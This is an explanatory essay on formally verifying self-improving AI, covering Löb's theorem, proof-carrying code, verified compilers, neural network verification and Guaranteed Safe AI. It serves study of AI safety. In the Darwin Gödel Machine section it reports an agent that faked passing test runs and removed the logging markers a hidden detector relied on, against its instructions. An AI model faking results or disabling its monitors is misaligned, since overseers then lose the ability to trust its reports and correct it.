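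Nobody appears to have built a Gödel machine that does useful work. Language models could make the search for proofs much faster, but writing the axioms is a harder problem. To prove that a new program will earn a household robot more reward, the machine needs a formal model of the household, including the people in it. Schmidhuber argues that scientists can formalize any assumption they can write a paper about. But a model detailed enough to prove which of two programs will do better over a lifetime would be far more ambitious than the models of processors and operating systems used for verification so far. Engineers usually test such changes to find out whether they help.

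Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is worthwhile, but he expects some proofs to be easy. For example, it should be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the small effort of the change. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is a good idea, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the machine can prove about that.

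### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Löb's theorem says, for any statement φ:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove the statement in quotation marks only if it can also prove φ itself, even though the statement means only that T is reliable about φ. For example, let φ be 0 = 1. The statement becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because 0 is not 1, this means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

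The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself:

S: "If T proves S, then φ."

Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose T proves S. Since a program can check that proof, T also proves the statement "T proves S". Combining this with S gives a proof of φ.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
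3. Together with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves S, then φ".
4. That statement is S, so T proves S.
5. By step 1, T proves φ.

### Why a program cannot approve its equal

Suppose a program performs an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Before it can install a new version that finds proofs faster but uses the same T and follows the same rule, it must find a proof in T that the new version will perform only safe actions.

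The old version can't check the new version's actions one by one in advance, because the new version is supposed to think of actions that the old one would miss. All it knows is that the new version will perform an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that all those actions will be safe, T would have to prove this for every b:

If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including deleting all the backups. If T can also prove that deleting the backups is unsafe, it is inconsistent, and its proofs establish nothing. So if T is consistent and can prove even one action unsafe, this argument can't be used to approve the new version.

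The same thing happens if the new version is an exact copy of the old one. The old version acts on every safety proof it finds, but it cannot prove that acting on such proofs is always safe. Programs with limited memory and time face the same difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to them too.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle*. It also affects the Gödel machine. To prove that a faster proof searcher is an improvement, the machine seems to need a proof that the rewrites this searcher accepts will be good. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, an assumption people can make from outside the machine but the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

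### Logical ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each new version a weaker theory. Start with a theory T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. A program that uses T₀ can't approve another program that uses T₀.

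The countdown could start at a trillion, so it wouldn't have to run out in practice. But a program could still never approve a replacement that can prove as much as it can, so each new version would be able to prove slightly less than the one before. That is an odd property for a self-improving system, though the losses would mainly be in what it could prove about other theories, so they might not matter for most tasks.

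One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions replaces the explicit countdown with a whole number, κ, whose value the axioms don't specify. Each version of the program reasons with a theory T(κ), which includes the assumption that T(κ − 1) is reliable if κ is greater than zero. Because κ is unspecified, the current version and its replacement can follow the same written rules. However, the guarantee depends on κ being large enough, and κ doesn't measure anything in the machine or the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that they had only partly solved the underlying problem, and left open how a self-modifying program should make decisions under uncertainty.

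Removing the countdown completely can cause a different problem. Suppose a program must make sure that a button is eventually pressed, and it may leave the job to its replacement. If every version can prove that its replacement will get the button pressed, every version can leave the job to the next, and the button is never pressed. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. It affects goals that a program can postpone, such as "eventually press the button", but not rules such as "never press the button".

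In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a proof assistant that uses higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish between an outer HOL, in which people write proofs, and an inner HOL, a formal description of the same logic inside the outer one. They wanted to be able to conclude φ from "inner HOL proves φ".

An earlier theorem showed that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every *model* of it, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which the inner version of φ has the same meaning as the outer one. For example, the inner function "Suc" has to add 1, as the outer one does, because otherwise the inner proof would not establish the outer statement.

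HOL can't prove that such a model exists, because that would prove HOL's own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinity so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Set theorists often study this assumption, but their standard axioms can't prove it.

Inner HOL lacks the extra assumption, so, as in the countdown, it can't repeat the argument about another copy of HOL inside itself. To allow several rounds, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and use a technique related to the hidden number κ. They designed this extension for systems that replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing.

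Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that considers its replacement's conclusions 99.9999% reliable has not claimed that they are always true, so Löb's theorem doesn't force it to accept all of them. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some first results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Small risks still add up. To keep the total risk over a million rewrites below 1%, each rewrite would need a risk of no more than about one in 100 million, and the agent's estimate of that risk would have to be right.

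### A fixed checker

Engineers can often avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker out of the part that changes. The checker then accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof of one stated property.

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea in 1996 as *proof-carrying code*. The recipient of a program, such as an operating-system kernel, publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the supplier does that, so the recipient needs only a small, fast checker. A digital signature shows who supplied a program, but even trusted programmers make mistakes.

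Here is how this could work for a program that controls a greenhouse heater and is allowed to rewrite the routine that sets the power:

```
power(temp):                      # current version
    if temp < 20:  return 60
    else:          return 0
```

The wiring overheats above 80% power. The rule is therefore that for every whole-number temperature from −50 to 50 degrees, the routine must return a number from 0 to 80. Suppose the program proposes to heat more in colder weather:

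```
power(temp):                      # first patch
    if temp < 20:  return 4 * (20 - temp)
    else:          return 0
```

The verification condition for the changed line is

if −50 ≤ temp < 20, then 0 ≤ 4 × (20 − temp) ≤ 80.

At 10 degrees the patch gives 40, which is fine, but at −5 degrees it gives 100. The condition is false, so a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of it. The program can then propose this instead:

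```
    if temp < 20:  return min(80, 4 * (20 - temp))
```

The result can't exceed 80, because it is the smaller of 80 and another number. It can't be negative either, because 20 − temp is positive whenever temp is below 20. The program writes this argument as a formal proof and submits it to a fixed routine:

```
install(patch, proof):
    condition = make_condition(patch)
    if check(proof, condition):   replace power with patch
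    else:                         keep the old version
```

The fixed routine computes the condition itself. If the program could choose the condition, it could submit a harmful patch with a proof that 1 = 1.

Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because the condition is about temperatures and power, not what T can prove. We can argue from outside that the original routine and every accepted patch meet the condition, so every version does. We have to trust T and the checker, but T never has to prove its own reliability, and the program that writes the patches doesn't have to be reliable.

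For this to work, it must be impossible to bypass the checker. The full rule must therefore forbid a patch from writing outside its own memory, because it could otherwise overwrite "install". The rule must also require every call to finish in time, because a routine that never returns could leave the heater on. Tools can prove properties like these, as the eBPF verifier does for small programs, but a routine that always returns 0 satisfies the whole rule and still lets the plants freeze.

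The obstacle returns under a much more ambitious rule, such as one requiring every action to have good consequences. Suppose the new version may act whenever it finds a proof in T that an action meets this rule. To approve that version in advance, the program would again need a proof that T is reliable. It could avoid this by sending each action to the fixed checker with its own proof, so that no version would have to approve another's reasoning. The system would then need a proof for everything it does, and someone would have to define "good consequences" formally.

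### Verified programs that change or check themselves

Proving even simple facts about self-modifying code requires changing the usual methods. Hoare's rules assume that a program's text stays the same while it runs. If a program replaces its instruction "add 1 to x" with "add 2 to x" before running it, a proof based on the original text will give the wrong value for x.

Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, developed a version of Hoare's method that treats instructions as ordinary data in memory. The precondition for running an instruction must therefore also describe what is stored at its address. The method applies to programs that load, generate or overwrite code as they run, such as the small program that starts an operating system.

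Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* proves the correctness of a compiler that generates machine code and runs it immediately. The proof's model of the processor includes the instruction cache, because a processor may keep running an old copy of an instruction after a program has overwritten it. One version of the compiler generates all the code at once, and another generates each piece when the program first needs it. Myreen verified the compiler itself, so users don't need a separate proof for each piece of code it generates. This works well when every new piece has to meet the same specification, which here is to match the original program's behavior.

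Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa comes closer to a program that approves its own replacement. It starts with a simple proof checker, A, and moves through a series of more powerful ones, B, C and so on. A checks a proof that B accepts only formulas that A could also accept, then B checks a similar proof about C. The last checker can also search for proofs. Davis used it to find the proofs about the earlier checkers and write them out in a form that A can check.

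The later checkers are more powerful because they accept shorter proofs, not because they can prove more. For example, B might let a proof reorder a long sum in one step, where A needs a separate step for each swap. To verify B, we have to show that A could always fill in the missing steps. The theorem is

if B accepts φ, then A has a proof of φ.

It doesn't include the claim that φ is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. People conclude that φ is true because they trust A. The same method could let a self-modifying system repeatedly speed up its checker without the countdown, as long as it never needs a stronger theory.

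A still needs a justification from outside. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, provided one using another theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core, 1,700 lines of Lisp, implements that logic correctly. They then combined this with a proof about the machine code that runs the Lisp program. The final theorem is that Milawa never claims to have proved anything false when it runs on this system.

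The CakeML project verified a compiler that compiles itself. Its developers wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that whenever it compiles a program, the resulting machine code behaves as the program should. They then applied the function to the compiler's own source code, inside HOL4. The theorem covers that source code too, so the resulting machine code provably implements the compiler. CompCert lacks this guarantee because people have to build it with an unverified compiler.

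Self-compilation without a proof can be dangerous. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a back door into each new version of itself, even after someone removes every trace of it from the source code. CakeML's theorem rules out such a back door in the machine code it covers, provided that HOL4 and the model of the processor are correct.

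However, CakeML doesn't decide whether to install its next version. When its developers change the compiler, they have to update the proof in HOL4. CakeML can still provide a good foundation for a fixed checker. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, proved HOL's rules sound and produced a verified CakeML implementation of the proof checker in HOL Light, the proof assistant that Amazon uses for its assembly code. Their soundness proof has to assume more about sets than HOL can prove, because of Gödel's theorem.

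### When the checker or the rule has to change

A system that runs for decades will probably outgrow its original checker or rule. The old checker can approve some changes but not others:

| Change | Can the old checker approve it? |
|---|---|
| A faster checker that accepts only what the old one could | Yes, as in Milawa |
| A checker with a stronger theory | Not in general, because the old theory can't prove the new one reliable |
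| A lower power limit for the heater, such as 70% | Yes, because any routine that stays below 70% also stays below 80% |
| A higher limit, such as 90% | No, because the old rule forbids it |
| A new processor | Only if the old model also describes it correctly |

If the checker itself has a bug, like those that Lean's developers fixed in 2026, its approval of its own repair is very weak evidence that the repair is correct. People have to repair the checker from outside and then recheck every patch it had accepted.

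A stronger theory is less urgent. The proofs about the heater use only simple arithmetic, and most proofs about software don't need unusual axioms. A system would mainly need a stronger theory to approve a version whose safety depends on the reliability of its own proofs.

Rules about behavior are more likely to need changing. Suppose an electrician replaces the greenhouse's wiring, so 90% power is now safe. No proof from the old rule can justify the higher limit, since the old rule never allows 90%.

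Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This rule protects mistaken goals as well as good ones. If someone accidentally rewards the machine for using electricity instead of keeping the plants warm, it may be able to prove that a correction would lower its reward. The reasoning in Yudkowsky's example of the pill has the same drawback, since someone who already enjoyed murder might refuse a pill that cured them.

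Designers who expect to make mistakes therefore have to write the original rule so that it allows corrections. For the heater, the rule could be that the power never exceeds the latest limit signed with the owner's digital key. The owner could then raise the limit to 90% without changing the checker. But a thief with the key could raise it to 100%, and so could an owner who hadn't checked how much power the wiring can carry.

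## Which parts of a self-improving AI system can be verified today?

AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves, but they rely on tests instead of proofs. An AI agent consists of a trained model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to improve itself. It can edit its scaffold, which is usually fast and easy to undo, or it can help change the model, for example by generating data for further training or by grading answers. Developers also use agents to write the code that trains later models.

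How much anyone can prove depends on which part of the system changes. Scaffolds and training programs are ordinary software, but training produces a model made of millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, that nobody chose by hand.

### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own scaffold. Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only if there is a proof that the rewrite helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For instance, a new testing tool may help one model but hinder another.

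The machine starts with a single coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

- It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
- That agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
- The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
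- If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The machine had modified itself to use a more precise editing tool, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also raised the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, from 19% to 59.5%.

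Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, show how such a search can exaggerate progress. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. A search that keeps the highest scorer partly selects for luck, or for tricks that work only on those 50 tasks.

In another experiment, one version of the agent cheated. The model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up test runs with passing results. Zhang and colleagues wanted the machine to fix this. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. The model copied these markers when it made up a test run, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake.

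One version got a perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The model could still invent test runs, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector from the agent, having seen more cheating when the agent could read it.

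In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent follows a fixed routine to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that routine editable too. Its agents raised their score at predicting which research papers a conference would accept from 0% to 71%, partly by learning to answer in the required format. The improved routine also helped when the researchers applied it to grading solutions to mathematical problems. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the model's weights, the tests or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

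*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from another branch's attempt at the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3% for this agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The agent used a newer model than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so the score doesn't show how much the new method helped. Another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which should make cheating harder.

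### The ordinary code

Engineers could use existing methods to verify much of the code that surrounds a model:

| Part | A property they could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent cannot read the test answers | Whether another file also gives them away |
| Update mechanism | A new version runs only if it passes the fixed checks | Whether the checks cover everything that matters |
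| Log | Every tool use in the log really happened | Whether the agent used the tool sensibly |
| Isolation | The agent can reach other programs only through one channel | What it sends through that channel |
| Numerical routines | The result is within a stated distance of the exact one | Whether the model's answer is right |

Amazon's access-rule checker already proves properties like the first, and a fixed checker for the greenhouse heater would enforce the second. The third would have blocked the trick with the markers, which worked because the detector relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. If a separate program had run the tools and recorded each use, engineers could have proved that no edit to the agent could alter the record. The detector would still have needed to recognize when the model claimed to have run a test, and no proof covers that step if the claim is in ordinary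 language.

Isolation takes more work to verify. An AI system can be contained by running it in a virtual machine under a *hypervisor*, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. According to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, a proof covering the compiled code of a hypervisor written in Rust would need well-tested formal descriptions of the processor, Rust, the compiler's internal language, and how the computer links and loads programs. Researchers have built many of these pieces, but each took a large group years, and combining them is still a research problem. Large models also run on many graphics processors at once, which adds hardware and drivers to describe.

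The specification for a faster numerical routine has to say how far its results may differ from those of the slower version. AI systems spend most of their computing time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so an agent that makes this code faster can save a lot of money. But the faster code often gives different results because it adds the numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

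### Training code

We can prove that a training program carries out its algorithm correctly, but this doesn't tell us what the trained model will do. Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts w × x. It has one training example, in which x is 1 and the right answer is 2. Each round of training does this:

w := w − 0.1 × 2 × (w − 2)

The squared error is (w − 2)², and its derivative is 2 × (w − 2), so each round moves w in the direction that reduces the error. Ignoring rounding, we can prove that each round multiplies the distance between w and 2 by 0.8, so almost none of the original distance remains after 50 rounds.

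The training program is correct, and the trained model predicts 6 when x is 3. But if the rule we intended was x² + 1, which also gives 2 when x is 1, the right answer is 10. No proof about the training program could reveal this error, because the program's input didn't show which rule we intended.

Engineers could prove that a language model's training program computes its derivatives correctly, uses only approved data and never reads the test answers. A mistake here could waste an expensive training run or make the model look better than it is. But a model can still learn something harmful from approved data, even if the algorithm is correct.

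The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its model's weights. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite the program that trains their model, but left this for future work because of the computing it would require.

### Trained weights

A trained network is also a program, and usually a simple one. To produce one output, it does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and a few other operations. The halting problem is therefore no obstacle to verifying it, but networks are enormous, and it is hard to say what to prove about them.

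The property that researchers study most is stability. Suppose a network correctly recognizes a stop sign in a photograph. A verifier tries to prove that it would give the same answer for every version of the photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a tiny example of the calculation involved:

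```
y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 - x2
z  = y1 + y2
```

Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. Interval analysis finds that y1 and y2 both lie between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4. But x2 cancels out, which leaves z = 2 × x1, so z actually lies between −2 and 2. If the network's answer changes only when z exceeds 3, the answer is the same for all these inputs, but interval analysis can't prove it. Better verifiers express each value as a formula in the original inputs, which gives the exact range here.

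Real networks also contain steps that are harder to describe with simple formulas. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to use a looser bound or split the problem into two cases. Fifty such inputs can lead to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect a method that is fast for every network. Graphics processor memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle.

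Neural network verification has an annual contest, VNN-COMP. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the July 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This 94% success rate partly reflects the choice of tasks, because a set of tasks entered the main part only if at least half of the participants voted for it.

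The networks are tiny by the standards of current AI:

| Network | Parameters | What verifiers tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, for sentences | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules across ranges of speeds and positions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image do not change the answer |
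| VGGNet16, for images | 138 million | Changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values do not change the answer |

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Even this comparison overstates what verifiers can do, because some of the VGGNet16 tasks allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are closer in design to a language model, but their creators had to shrink them to make the tasks feasible.

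The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks and gave no incorrect results. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI can already write competitive verifiers for neural networks. But the contest doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Many of the tools also reason about exact numbers, while the networks compute with rounded ones, a gap similar to the one in Bentley's proof of binary search.

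Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One of the contest's image classifiers was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. It classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would classify 35% correctly despite such changes.

Stability is harder to define for language, because a small edit, such as adding "not" to a question, should sometimes change the answer. The safeNLP tasks start with several rewordings of a sentence. Another model turns each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing these lists. The proof may not cover a rewording left out of the original set, since it could fall outside the box.

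*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) points out that verifiers can't yet handle a complete large language model. Ladner and Althoff worked on single layers of models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Researchers often try to understand a layer by training a simpler network to imitate it, then checking which of the simpler network's features are active. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to calculate a limit on how far the imitation could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. Special training reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three could be proved to stay among the top 20.

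The model was part of the problem because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. No verifier could have proved the model stable in those cases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended a different kind of guarantee to GPT-2's second layer. It succeeded in 47.9% of cases, but only for very small changes to the numbers that represent the words.

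Larger and faster verifiers would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a stable model can still be harmful. For example, it can give the same harmful advice however someone words the question.

### Proving that AI is safe in the world

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a much more ambitious use of proof. They argued that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if they build it to provably meet human requirements. They expected AI to find the proofs, and hoped that researchers could extract understandable programs from trained networks. The results for GPT-2 suggest that extracting such programs is still a long way off.

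Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches with three components. For the greenhouse, they might look like this:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. Each hour, the greenhouse loses at most 2 degrees, and the heater adds at least 3 if it is on.
- A *safety specification* states what must not happen. The temperature must never be below 5 degrees at an hourly check.
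- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that model.

Suppose an AI system designs a controller that turns the heater on for an hour whenever the temperature is below 10 degrees. If the temperature is 10 or more, it falls no lower than 8 by the next check. If it is between 5 and 10, it rises by at least 1. A greenhouse that starts at 5 degrees or more therefore meets the specification at every check. To prove this, we don't have to predict the weather exactly or understand the weights of the model that designed the controller.

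But if someone leaves the door open on a cold night, the greenhouse may lose 6 degrees in an hour and fall from 10 degrees to 4 before the heater comes on. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to this greenhouse.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led.

The main objection is that most of the world is much harder to model than a greenhouse. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about the outcome. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers this and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann considers Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive critics. Hatfield-Dodds said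 in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal involving biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on reducing the risk to zero. The specification can limit the probability of harm, for example by requiring the chance of frost to be below 1 in 1,000 each winter. This goal is more realistic, but the world model then has to include the probability that someone leaves the door open. The guarantee will be wrong if that probability, which has to come from records or judgment, is wrong.

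A world model also doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. An engineer who isn't sure how fast the greenhouse loses heat can assume a higher figure and install a bigger heater. A commenter on Ammann's article asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. For an AI system that talks to people, a fully cautious model has to allow for someone following any suggestion, however harmful, which would make almost any conversation hard to prove safe. A narrower model might leave out the reaction that causes the harm. I know of no convincing answer to this.

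The critics are less persuasive about monitoring. One argues, in another comment on the article, that watching a system for unexpected behavior would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring is useful even then, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong. For example, if a thermometer records a loss of 6 degrees in an hour, the proof no longer applies, and someone can close the door.

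Work on open-source libraries and Signal in 2026 settled one part of this debate by showing that AI can make it practical to prove theorems about large, existing programs, as supporters had predicted. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working on ordinary software through Signal Shot. Tegmark (2026) states in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* that people write the specifications for that project and coding agents can write the proofs. The foundation's tools list every step that a proof assumes without justification.

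Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly in favor of using AI to write verified software, but that it was no substitute for making AI itself safe. The Signal proof didn't need a model of how people respond to what they read, so it is little evidence about whether anyone could build such a model.

The proofs also did not resolve his objection that an AI limited to producing verified software could not compete with a more general one. A company that let its AI act only with a proof of safety could sell greenhouse controllers and cryptographic code, but it would struggle to sell an AI tutor.
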